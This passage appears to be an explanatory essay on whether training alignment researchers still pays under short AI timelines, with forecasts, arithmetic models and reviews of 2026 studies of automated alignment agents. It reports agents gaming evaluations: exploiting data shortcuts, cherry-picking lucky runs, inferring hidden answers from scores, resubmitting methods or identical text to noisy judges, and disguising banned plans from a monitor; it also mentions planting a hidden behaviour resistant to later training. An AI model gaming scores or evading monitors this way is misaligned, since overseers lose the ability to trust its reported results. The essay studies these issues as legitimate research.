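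Only a much longer slowdown would give someone time to complete a PhD before the deadline. Lifland's group thinks many years are needed to make the risk very small, even with AI helping on safety, and that getting that much time would probably require an international agreement. The group recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating with China.

The table shows which of the three dates each forecast is closest to. None of the forecasts is specifically about alignment research.

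| Forecaster | Published | What the forecast concerns | Forecast | Closest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | AI that a company would not give up to keep its software engineers | Median of mid-2028 | Entry-level date |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Automated researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Expert date |
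| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Expert date |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Deadline |
| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown | Deadline |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after a rapid feedback loop | About 20% before 2029 | Deadline |
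| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Late limit for the entry-level and expert dates |
| Experts and superforecasters, in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* | Before METR's November 2026 report | AI research and development going three times as fast | By 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | A step towards the expert date |

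## How do shorter forecasts change the value of training someone?

If AI takes over alignment research sooner, people have fewer years to use their training, so all training is worth less. Long training loses the most value, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the loss. In some cases, though, waiting is better, and the clearest example comes from astronomy.

### When waiting finishes the job sooner

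Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when a scientist with a long calculation to run should put off starting it. They assumed, following Moore's law, that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Someone who buys a computer today has to live with its speed until the job ends, while someone who waits can buy a faster one for the same money. If the job would take N months on today's computer and the scientist waits s months before buying, it finishes after

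s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Waiting lengthens the first term and shrinks the second. If a job would take less than about 26 months (18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), the time saved never makes up for the wait, so starting at once is fastest. A longer job finishes earliest if the scientist waits until a new computer could do it in 26 months.

A job that needs 41.2 months on today's computer finishes sooner if the scientist waits a year to start it. By then, a new computer is about 1.59 times as fast and needs only 26 months, so the job finishes in month 38, which is 3.25 months sooner than if the scientist had started right away. The paper is partly a joke, but the arithmetic is sound.

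*You should delay engineering heavy research*, an early 2025 post by someone who works in AI safety, applies similar reasoning to that field. It suggests that researchers assume the coding time for a project halves every year, and then explain why they need to do the project now when it would take a quarter of the engineering in two years. At that rate, the 26-month threshold falls to about 17 months, which is still longer than many research projects. Waiting would not finish those projects sooner, but it would save effort that the researcher can spend on something more urgent.

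The author reviewed five of their own papers from 2024 and judged that about half were badly timed. One described a contest in attacking and defending language models that soon went out of date. Another, a 56-page study of whether AI forecasters give consistent answers, might have worked better as a quick 15-page paper. But the author thought it was right to publish a paper on how to steal part of a commercial model immediately, because others could already exploit the weakness. The author also makes an exception for projects that build lasting skills, and reports becoming a stronger researcher through the year's work.

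Alignment also has a deadline, which the scientist's calculation did not include. In the 41.2-month example, until month 32 the person who waits a year has done less work than the person who started immediately. If somebody needed whatever results existed in month 30, waiting would have been a mistake.

Unlike a calculation, which gives the same answer whenever it runs, early alignment work also shapes later work. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* relies on this when it argues that unfinished research can direct future AI systems. One commenter replied that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because people could spend the same hours on the safety of current systems, and that a flawed theory might misdirect those future systems. The factor of ten is only a guess, but the commenter makes a good point about other uses of the time.

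A similar exception applies to companies adopting AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models when they should adopt it and finds that expecting faster progress can make full adoption today less attractive than waiting. But what a company learns by using AI now can outweigh the benefit of waiting.

The comparison with a scientist who waits for a better computer is weakest when applied to people, because a person who puts off training stays untrained. Better AI tutors might speed up training somewhat, but probably not enough to change this. The case for not training someone therefore has to be that AI will replace them too soon, or that they could do more good elsewhere in the meantime.

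### Which work is worth more early

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considers which work to do first when a danger may be decades away. The main reason to leave work until later is what Ord calls nearsightedness, which means that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then find that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

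Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. It is worth more early because less effort is wasted. Self-improvement is also worth more early, since a degree earned early in a career leaves more years to use it. Growth includes investing money and recruiting people who can recruit others. Ord thinks an hour spent on growth early could produce a hundred hours of work later, but warns that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

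Ord is least sure about serial depth, the extent to which work has to happen in order. Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. If alignment needs a long chain of discoveries, a huge number of AI researchers working in parallel might still run out of time. But Ord does not know how many years ahead such work has to begin, and the examples from business suggest a couple of years at most.

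These effects could be large. Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. On this view, people should build the field first and do most of the specialist research later. One commenter objected that a field needs some real research from the start, because talking about research mostly attracts people who like to talk about it. Ord had already allowed for some early research for similar reasons.

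In 2014, Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be at least 25 to 35 years away. With much less time left, the same reasoning leads to different advice. Researchers can now study systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones, so it is easier to tell which work will be useful. Training counts as self-improvement for the person and growth for the field, and both take time to produce results. Ord anticipated this, writing that the best career advice might shift over the decades from building the movement to specialist technical work.

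### A simple model of useful years

The model below puts rough numbers on this. It is illustrative arithmetic, and the medians in it are examples, not forecasts.

Let L be the training lag in years, and let h be the yearly rate at which AI replaces the trainee, meaning that it takes over the work so completely that the person adds nothing. Assume h is constant. Because h is a continuous rate, the chance of replacement within any one year is slightly lower than h. If the median date for replacement is m years away, h = 0.693/m.

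The chance that someone finishes training before AI replaces them is exp(−hL). Because h is constant, anyone who does finish can expect another 1/h useful years, however long the training took. Multiplying the two gives

expected useful years = exp(−hL) / h.

At a three-year median, for example, h is 0.231. Someone who trains for five years has a 31.5% chance of finishing in time and, if they do, can expect 4.33 useful years, so at the start they can expect 1.36 useful years. The table compares this with a half-year fellowship and with the full sequence of courses and fellowships, which takes roughly a year and a half.

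| Training lag | 1-year median | 3-year median | 10-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 1.02 useful years | 3.86 | 13.9 |
| A year and a half | 0.51 | 3.06 | 13.0 |
| Five years | 0.05 | 1.36 | 10.2 |

To break even with the half-year route, the five-year route must make a person more valuable per year. Dividing the first row by the last gives the required ratio, which is about 23 at a one-year median, 2.8 at three years and 1.4 at ten. The formula is 2^(4.5/m), where m is the median in years and 4.5 is the number of extra years of training. The ratio doubles each time the extra training grows by the length of the median.

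With a median forecast of ten years, a PhD has to make someone only 40% more valuable, which seems quite achievable. With a median of one year, it would have to turn them into a different kind of researcher. The three-year case is the hardest to judge, because a PhD might or might not make someone 2.8 times as valuable, and the results that training programmes publish do not measure this.

Time spent waiting for a place counts as part of the lag. Over the 19 weeks between the close of applications and the start of the next MATS round, an applicant would lose about 8% of their expected useful years at a three-year median, and 22% at a one-year median. A fellowship could therefore gain a fair amount when timelines are short just by admitting people faster.

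*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) does a similar calculation with a real forecast. Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, used the forecasting site Metaculus, where users' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was July 2027. They gave a 9% chance that AGI already existed and a 41% chance that it was more than six years away. If AGI did not already exist, the chance that it was more than six years away was therefore 41/91, or 45%. Assuming that work done after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay would keep 45% of a career's value, so it would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact.

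Lawsen concluded that how well a particular PhD suits someone matters more than timelines do. That is reasonable at a median forecast of ten years or more, where the break-even is low and people differ a lot, but hard to defend at a median of one or two years. Tristan Cook made a similar objection in the comments on Lawsen's post, arguing that shorter forecasts should raise the standard of personal fit for starting a PhD.

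The right median also depends on the work, so two people with the same AI forecasts could use different medians for their careers. The median is probably close to the entry-level date for someone who mainly runs experiments, and to the expert date for someone who judges conceptual arguments.

### What the simple model leaves out

PhD students do useful research before they graduate. Lawsen compares a PhD to an entry-level research job, though students in the United States often spend much of the first year or two in classes. Suppose a student is half as productive throughout the degree as someone who has finished a fellowship. At a three-year median, this adds 1.48 useful years to the 1.36 after graduation, for a total of 2.85. The break-even falls from 2.8 to 1.7, or to 1.9 if the fellow also works at half productivity during the fellowship.

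This helps only if the student's research is about alignment or something close to it, which, as Lawsen notes, a PhD does not guarantee. At a one-year median, the student's expected total rises from 0.05 to 0.74 useful years, but 94% of that total comes from work done before graduation. The main reason for such a student to do a PhD therefore becomes the research they can do in its first year, and they might do better in a job that involves the same research without the classes.

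Human-directed automation could make trained people much more valuable for a while. Suppose it adds a final year in which people who have already finished training are worth ten times as much as before, because each one directs many AI systems. At a three-year median, this raises the value of the half-year route from 3.86 to 12.8 and that of the five-year route from 1.36 to 4.5. Both values more than triple, so the prospect of such a period is a strong reason not to stop training people altogether.

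But the ratio between the two routes is still 2.8, because someone with a long training lag is as likely to miss the extra year as the years before it. The extra year favours the longer route only if people with deeper training gain more from it. If the half-year trainee were worth ten times as much in that year, the PhD graduate would have to be worth about 36 times as much for the two routes to be equally valuable, assuming the degree had no other benefit. If the period lasted only a few weeks, which Bradt thought possible, it would add very little to either figure.

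Deep knowledge might also delay a researcher's replacement by AI. If the median time until AI can replace them is three years for a fellow but 5.2 for a PhD graduate, the two routes offer the same number of useful years, even if the graduate is no more productive per year. This may be the best argument for long training when AI is advancing quickly, but it fails if the deadline comes first.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance also favours long training, because it always leaves some chance that replacement will come late. At a three-year median, all of the PhD student's useful time after graduation depends on late replacement. If replacement were known to be exactly three years away, the half-year trainee would have 2.5 useful years after training and the PhD student would have none, though the student's research during the degree would still count for 1.5 years at half productivity.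 If it were known to be ten years away, the trainee would have 9.5 useful years and the PhD student five, and the break-even would be 1.9 instead of 1.4.

### Planning when nobody knows the date

The date is very uncertain, which makes long training more worthwhile than a single median suggests. Suppose the median is equally likely to be two years or 20 years. The five-year route gives 0.5 useful years in the fast case and 24.3 in the slow case, an average of 12.4, about 98% of which comes from the slow case. The half-year route gives 2.4 and 28.4, an average of 15.4. To match that, five years of training needs to make someone only 1.24 times as valuable per year.

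The combined forecast has a median of 5.2 years. Someone who planned around the median alone would calculate a break-even of 1.8 and might wrongly reject the PhD. The slow case includes some useful years beyond the end of any normal career, but ignoring everything after 40 years raises the break-even only to about 1.3.

In the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that almost everyone should plan for a spread like this, because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. Even people famous for short timelines have wide distributions. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a median of 2030, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. A constant yearly chance with the same median would put the upper end at about 2039. Long training looks better under forecasts with such long tails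 than under the simple model.

Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord had decided against writing another book because it would take about five years to have an effect, but now thinks this was a mistake. With only a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, the book keeps 80% of its value. Ord lists completing a PhD and training promising students as other projects that take years to have an effect. If someone's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years, Ord guesses that it would still be the best about half the time after considering them.

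The estimate for the book does not apply directly to an alignment PhD. AI could replace a researcher years before it transforms the world, and AI research is among the first kinds of work that companies are trying to automate. Ord also wrote before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which led some people to shorten their forecasts. Someone can agree with Ord that forecasts should cover a range of dates and still put more weight on the next few years.

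*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, written by a first-year university student, shows how easily a calculation of this kind can go wrong. It compares a sprint into technical research with several years of slower preparation. The sprint produces 5 units of impact if AI comes soon and 2 if it comes later, while preparation produces 0 if AI comes soon and 50 if it comes later. At even odds, the expected impact is 25 for preparation and 3.5 for the sprint. The sprint becomes the better choice only if the probability of short timelines is above about 91%.

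The student admits that the numbers are made up, and the result depends almost entirely on the 50 units for preparation, which implies that preparation makes someone 25 times as effective as sprinting if there is enough time. If preparation produced 6 units, three times as much as the sprint, the student would need to be only 44% sure of short timelines to prefer the sprint. An uncertain date makes long training more attractive, but the estimate of its benefit still has to be realistic.

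### Does work count for more if AI comes soon?

So far, the model has treated every useful year as equally valuable. If a year of work does more good when AI is coming soon, the fast case should get more weight, and long training looks worse. With even odds of a two-year and a 20-year median, the break-even rises from 1.24 to 1.4 if work in the fast case is three times as valuable, and to 1.7 if it is nine times as valuable.

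In a reply to Lawsen, Todd suggested one reason to give early work more weight. If the AI safety field is still growing by 10 to 20% a year when the danger arrives, doing a year of field-building one year earlier makes it 10 to 20% more valuable. Todd thought early research might gain similarly because later work builds on earlier work, so 100 people working for one year would achieve much less than ten people working for ten. If all of a trainee's work gained 10 to 20% in value for each year earlier it was done, the break-even would rise from 2.8 to 4.3–6.4 at a three-year median, and from 1.4 to 2.1–3.1 at a ten-year median.

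That is a big change, but some effects work in the other direction. Lawsen replied that people working shortly before AGI will have a much better understanding of what it looks like, and that experienced researchers may become more valuable as a growing field fills with beginners who need direction. A PhD also replaces the most junior years of a research career, which are usually the least productive. Todd agreed that there were reasons work could become more valuable closer to AGI.

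*Timelines to what?* shows how sensitive the answer is to the forecast, using the example of a two-year master's degree in public policy. The student would study from January 2027 to December 2028 and then be 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, starting work immediately and taking the degree are equally valuable, because the first gives seven years of work and the second gives five years that are each worth 1.4. If the forecast is a spread of dates instead, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

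The post then accounts for when the most important decisions about AI will happen, using rough estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The student gives up the first 15 points but gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so the degree is still the better choice. Finally, the post treats work as three times as valuable if the decisions come before 2029 and a third as valuable if they come after 2036. After rescaling to 100%, the student gives up 44 points to gain 17, which makes the degree a much worse choice.

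The author took these multipliers from a survey about a slightly different question and says they may be totally wrong. But their exact size hardly matters, because on the post's other assumptions, the degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in 2029–2036. The result depends more on the assumption that the student does nothing useful before graduating. If the student were half as effective during the degree as in a job, the threshold would rise to 2.4.

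Work may be worth more under short timelines because fewer people are working on the problem and it is easier to predict which companies and methods will matter. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, weighs these reasons against others. It compares three dates for fully automated AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It uses "leverage" to mean the good someone can expect to do if a given date is right, leaving aside how likely that date is.

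The leverage of work to prevent AI takeover depends on how much the work reduces the risk and how good the future would be without a takeover. Two people at Forethought separately estimated the second factor by multiplying four probabilities, such as the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates differ greatly, but both are higher for 2035, by 29% and 54%. On their figures, reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

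Both estimates are very rough, and the pair say that on another day they might have put 2027 first. They still find it plausible that researchers who know the field well and can start immediately would have enough extra influence in the 2027 case to justify focusing on it. They recommend that funders give more weight to dates around 2035, partly because that leaves time to start organisations and train new researchers.

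Newcomers need training before they can contribute. Someone who begins a half-year fellowship in January 2027 would have about six months for useful work before the end of that year, and a PhD student who started at the same time would still be in the first year. Most of the extra leverage in the 2027 case therefore goes to people who are already trained. This is a good reason for an experienced researcher not to leave for a degree, but a weaker reason for a student to give up on long training, since the student could contribute little in the 2027 case anyway.

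A commenter on *Broad Timelines* defends a focus on short timelines by arguing that work aimed at them usually stays useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives early. This seems true of training. A fellow who finishes in six months can still start a PhD later if progress is slow, but a student who needs all five years of a PhD to become useful cannot recover that time if progress is fast.

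People can also change course as they learn more, but they learn fairly little from the mere fact that AI has not replaced them yet. Someone who gives even odds to a two-year and a 20-year median time until replacement would, after two years without being replaced, raise the probability of the 20-year median only to 65%. Lawsen points out that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to get into one, which makes starting less risky. However, a student who waits for AGI before leaving will have waited too long.

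## What have automated alignment researchers achieved so far?

AI agents have outscored experienced researchers on alignment problems that a computer can grade, but they have done much worse on open-ended research questions. Most of the evidence for the agents' success comes from two 2026 studies that grew partly out of Anthropic's fellowship, so trainees helped build systems that may eventually compete with them.

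### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first study, from April, returned to the problem behind OpenAI's 2023 experiment, which is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is weaker. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small open model as the teacher and one about eight times its size as the student. In the main task, a model judged which of two chat answers was better. The aim was to find a training method that let the student outperform the teacher despite the mistakes in the teacher's labels.

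The score for each method was the "performance gap recovered":

(student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result is what the same student achieves after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 75% has gained 15 of the 20 points, so it has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

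Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each agent could train models in its own workspace and send predictions to a server that returned a score. The agents shared findings and code on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

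Some of the automated researchers' methods were simple. One recovered 0.68 of the gap by training the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was surest about, and then more gently on all of them. Another reached 0.75 by keeping the examples whose labels best fitted patterns already in the student, an idea the authors call "alien". Several successes came from directions the authors had expected to fail. They could still understand all the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

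The agents' real advantage is probably smaller than the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. The two people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If each person worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they had many chances to fit their methods to the test questions.

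The agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem. They found shortcuts in the data that made the teacher unnecessary, picked out lucky training runs, and worked out some hidden answers from the scores the server returned. None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and the agents found others after the authors patched the system. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

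### Did the methods work elsewhere?

A fairer test is whether a method works on problems that the agents did not use to develop it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on such problems, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in math and 0.47 in coding, the latter still double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in math but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

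The only trial on a production model failed. The team applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's training systems, and the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's summary both describe the method as the agents' best, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the best and give its original score as 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect the trial failed because their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. One failed trial of one method is weak evidence against the whole approach, but the April study has still not shown any benefit to a real product.

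The researchers helped the agents' search by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing how much weight each example gets. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, and their final score was almost triple the human baseline, or a little below 0.7. More detailed instructions hurt performance. In early trials, agents required to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow, which ran small experiments first and committed to full training only if those worked. Giving agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also hurt performance. The comparison of starting points rests on one team of nine agents in each condition, and the researchers did not test the workflow finding at full scale.

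### Ten failures with a score

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, one at a time. For each, four other agents first surveyed the published research, and then five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any result, and use it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. Before training, another copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

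Each failure had three to five benchmarks, each scored by how much of the gap to a perfect result the training closed. For example, a model that behaved well in 50% of cases before training and 80% afterwards had closed 60% of the gap. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, compared with 60% under an ordinary average, so agents had to improve on every benchmark. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

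The table gives the agents' best result for each failure, the number of ideas human researchers submitted, and how long the agents took to beat the best human idea.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by agents | Human ideas | Hours to beat the best one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressed | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
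| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | none | – |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
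| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | none | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | none | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

To test whether the methods generalised, the researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The trained models outperformed the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

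These checks make the August results more convincing than those from April, but they also show how easily a score can mislead. In an extra test on prompt injection, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model slightly worse on a third. Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. In the Petri conversations about deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' rankings reduced this to 5.4, while the winning method reduced it to 5.7. Mid-ranked methods already provided most of the benefit, though the researchers checked this for only two failures, with four methods for each.

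The check on general abilities was also loose. The trained models followed instructions less well in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, and the check would have missed any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version describes the same results more accurately. It drops "reliably", limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and says the methods "largely" preserved general abilities.

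The researchers found less cheating than in April, flagging 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a banned plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cases, because it was a copy of the same model as the agents and relied partly on the agents revealing such plans in their written reasoning.

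The August study also tested a model closer to a real product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual process. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours designing training data for it. Sonnet's best dataset had only about 2,400 examples but closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet was optimising for scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure. That audit covered only ten failures, and a released model has to behave well in many other ways.

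### The comparison with 28 researchers

The research team recruited 28 people through a data company, Surge AI, to provide the human ideas. Each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea as written, trained the model three times, and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods.

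The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). This average includes two failures on which every human idea scored zero, so any valid method that scored above zero was enough to win. It also includes power seeking, where the only human idea failed the check on general abilities. For the remaining four failures, the average was 8.6 hours, or about one working day.

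This should worry anyone who plans to spend years learning to do this kind of work. A newcomer who had just finished the full sequence of courses and fellowships, including a MATS extension, would have less safety experience than the average participant. However, the participants never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while an agent could fix a mistake an hour later. A single mistake could reduce a participant's score to zero, because a method scored zero if it failed to improve one of the benchmarks.

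The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

Some ways of presenting the results make the difference look even larger. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas, including the bad ones. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one. Those two methods were also similar. Both trained the model to answer questions under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples.

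People in the April study could iterate, but only on existing methods, while those in the August study could propose new methods but not iterate. Neither study let experienced researchers do both for as many hours as the agents had, so neither measures how much better the agents are than a person doing the job normally.

### Does human guidance help the agents?

If experienced people could point the agents in a better direction, that would be a good reason to train more such people. Chen and colleagues tested one version of this by giving each of 30 new runs one of the human ideas. They told the agents to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if another approach clearly worked better. In 30 other runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

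In a second test, on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams with no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams whose five agents each started from a different one, with seven runs of each kind. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error. Starting from five different ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts as the agents settled on the same family of methods.

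This seems to conflict with the April finding that varied starting points helped. One possible explanation is that the August agents, unlike April's, began with a survey of the research, which may already have supplied the directions that people had to provide in April. On sycophancy, agents with neither internet access nor the survey closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% for agents with a survey but no internet access. Each figure comes from a single run, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, the agents used human guidance in the form of published papers. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique.

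The seeding test is fairly good evidence that a specific suggestion about method adds little once the goal and scoring are set. It does not show that the agents could have chosen the goal or scoring themselves. People chose the ten failures to study and the benchmarks to represent them, and they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. They also set the rules for which methods counted.

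Those choices had a large effect. In a separate week-long run, twelve agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a larger model. The method with the highest safety score got 48, but its model refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had anticipated this and set a limit on such refusals in advance, and the best method within the limit scored 22. Without the limit, the agents would have delivered the higher-scoring but less useful model. A person who can foresee such a problem may help a team of agents more than one who can suggest another training method, though neither study measured this.

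### What an hour of research costs

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour, nearly 38 times as much. The $4 covers only the use of the Claude model, while April's figure of $22 an hour also includes the computing power for training. By the April figure, a researcher costs about seven times as much as an agent. Both comparisons use the rate for experienced contractors, whereas a MATS fellow's stipend comes to about $40 an hour for a 40-hour week.

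The total costs of the humans and the agents are closer than their hourly rates, because the agents worked many more hours. At $150 an hour, 30 ideas that each took the full eight hours would cost $36,000. Five agents working for 48 hours on each of the seven failures would use 1,680 agent-hours, which would cost $6,720 at $4 an hour or about $37,000 at April's rate. For that money, the agents tested more than 1,000 methods. The human total leaves out the computing power needed to test the ideas, and both totals leave out the staff who built the benchmarks and the system. The agents are clearly a cheap way to run many experiments, but we can infer little from an hourly rate about problems that more experiments would not solve.

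### Research without a clear score

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. They treat work like the April study as an early stage of automation, in which people still set the targets and judge how far the results generalise. They worry mainly about later stages. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, where human experts may matter more.

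*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the best outside test of open-ended work, and it used the same model as the August study, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model's input data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude and extra funds for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

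The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got 2 and the other got 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". But the agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' early hypotheses were also close to those of the original authors.

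The agents went wrong in deciding what to do next, which is a fairly direct failure of research taste. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas would work, and finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent. In round after round of review, AI reviewers raised many of the same problems with the drafts as the human experts did. But the reviewers listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, adding caveats when they needed to start again.

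Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own views about how to answer the questions. But a rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may well do better. For now, the contrast with the August study suggests that the agents' success there owed a lot to getting a score after every attempt, which showed whether they were getting closer.

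Unlike human fellows, the agents also worked without a mentor. A beginner left alone with the same question for six days might have produced a poor paper too. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether an hour of expert advice could have rescued the agents' projects. If it could, the field would still need experts but might have less use for beginners.

Arcadia Impact's alignment team runs fleets of four to six Claude agents on its own research problems, and *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three of these runs. The most open-ended task was to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions. An AI judge scored the drafts. The agents soon worked out that the scores were noisy and resubmitted the same text, hoping for a higher one. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers then asked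 for real research, but the agents kept chasing the score. The team admits that asking the agents to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged this.

In the most successful run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training would not remove it. Their first attempts already got the top mark, so the score could no longer measure progress. The agents then invented harder tests and found methods that passed them. Much the same thing happened when the team repeated the run. So agents can sometimes devise a better measure than the one people give them, at least when the goal behind it is clear.

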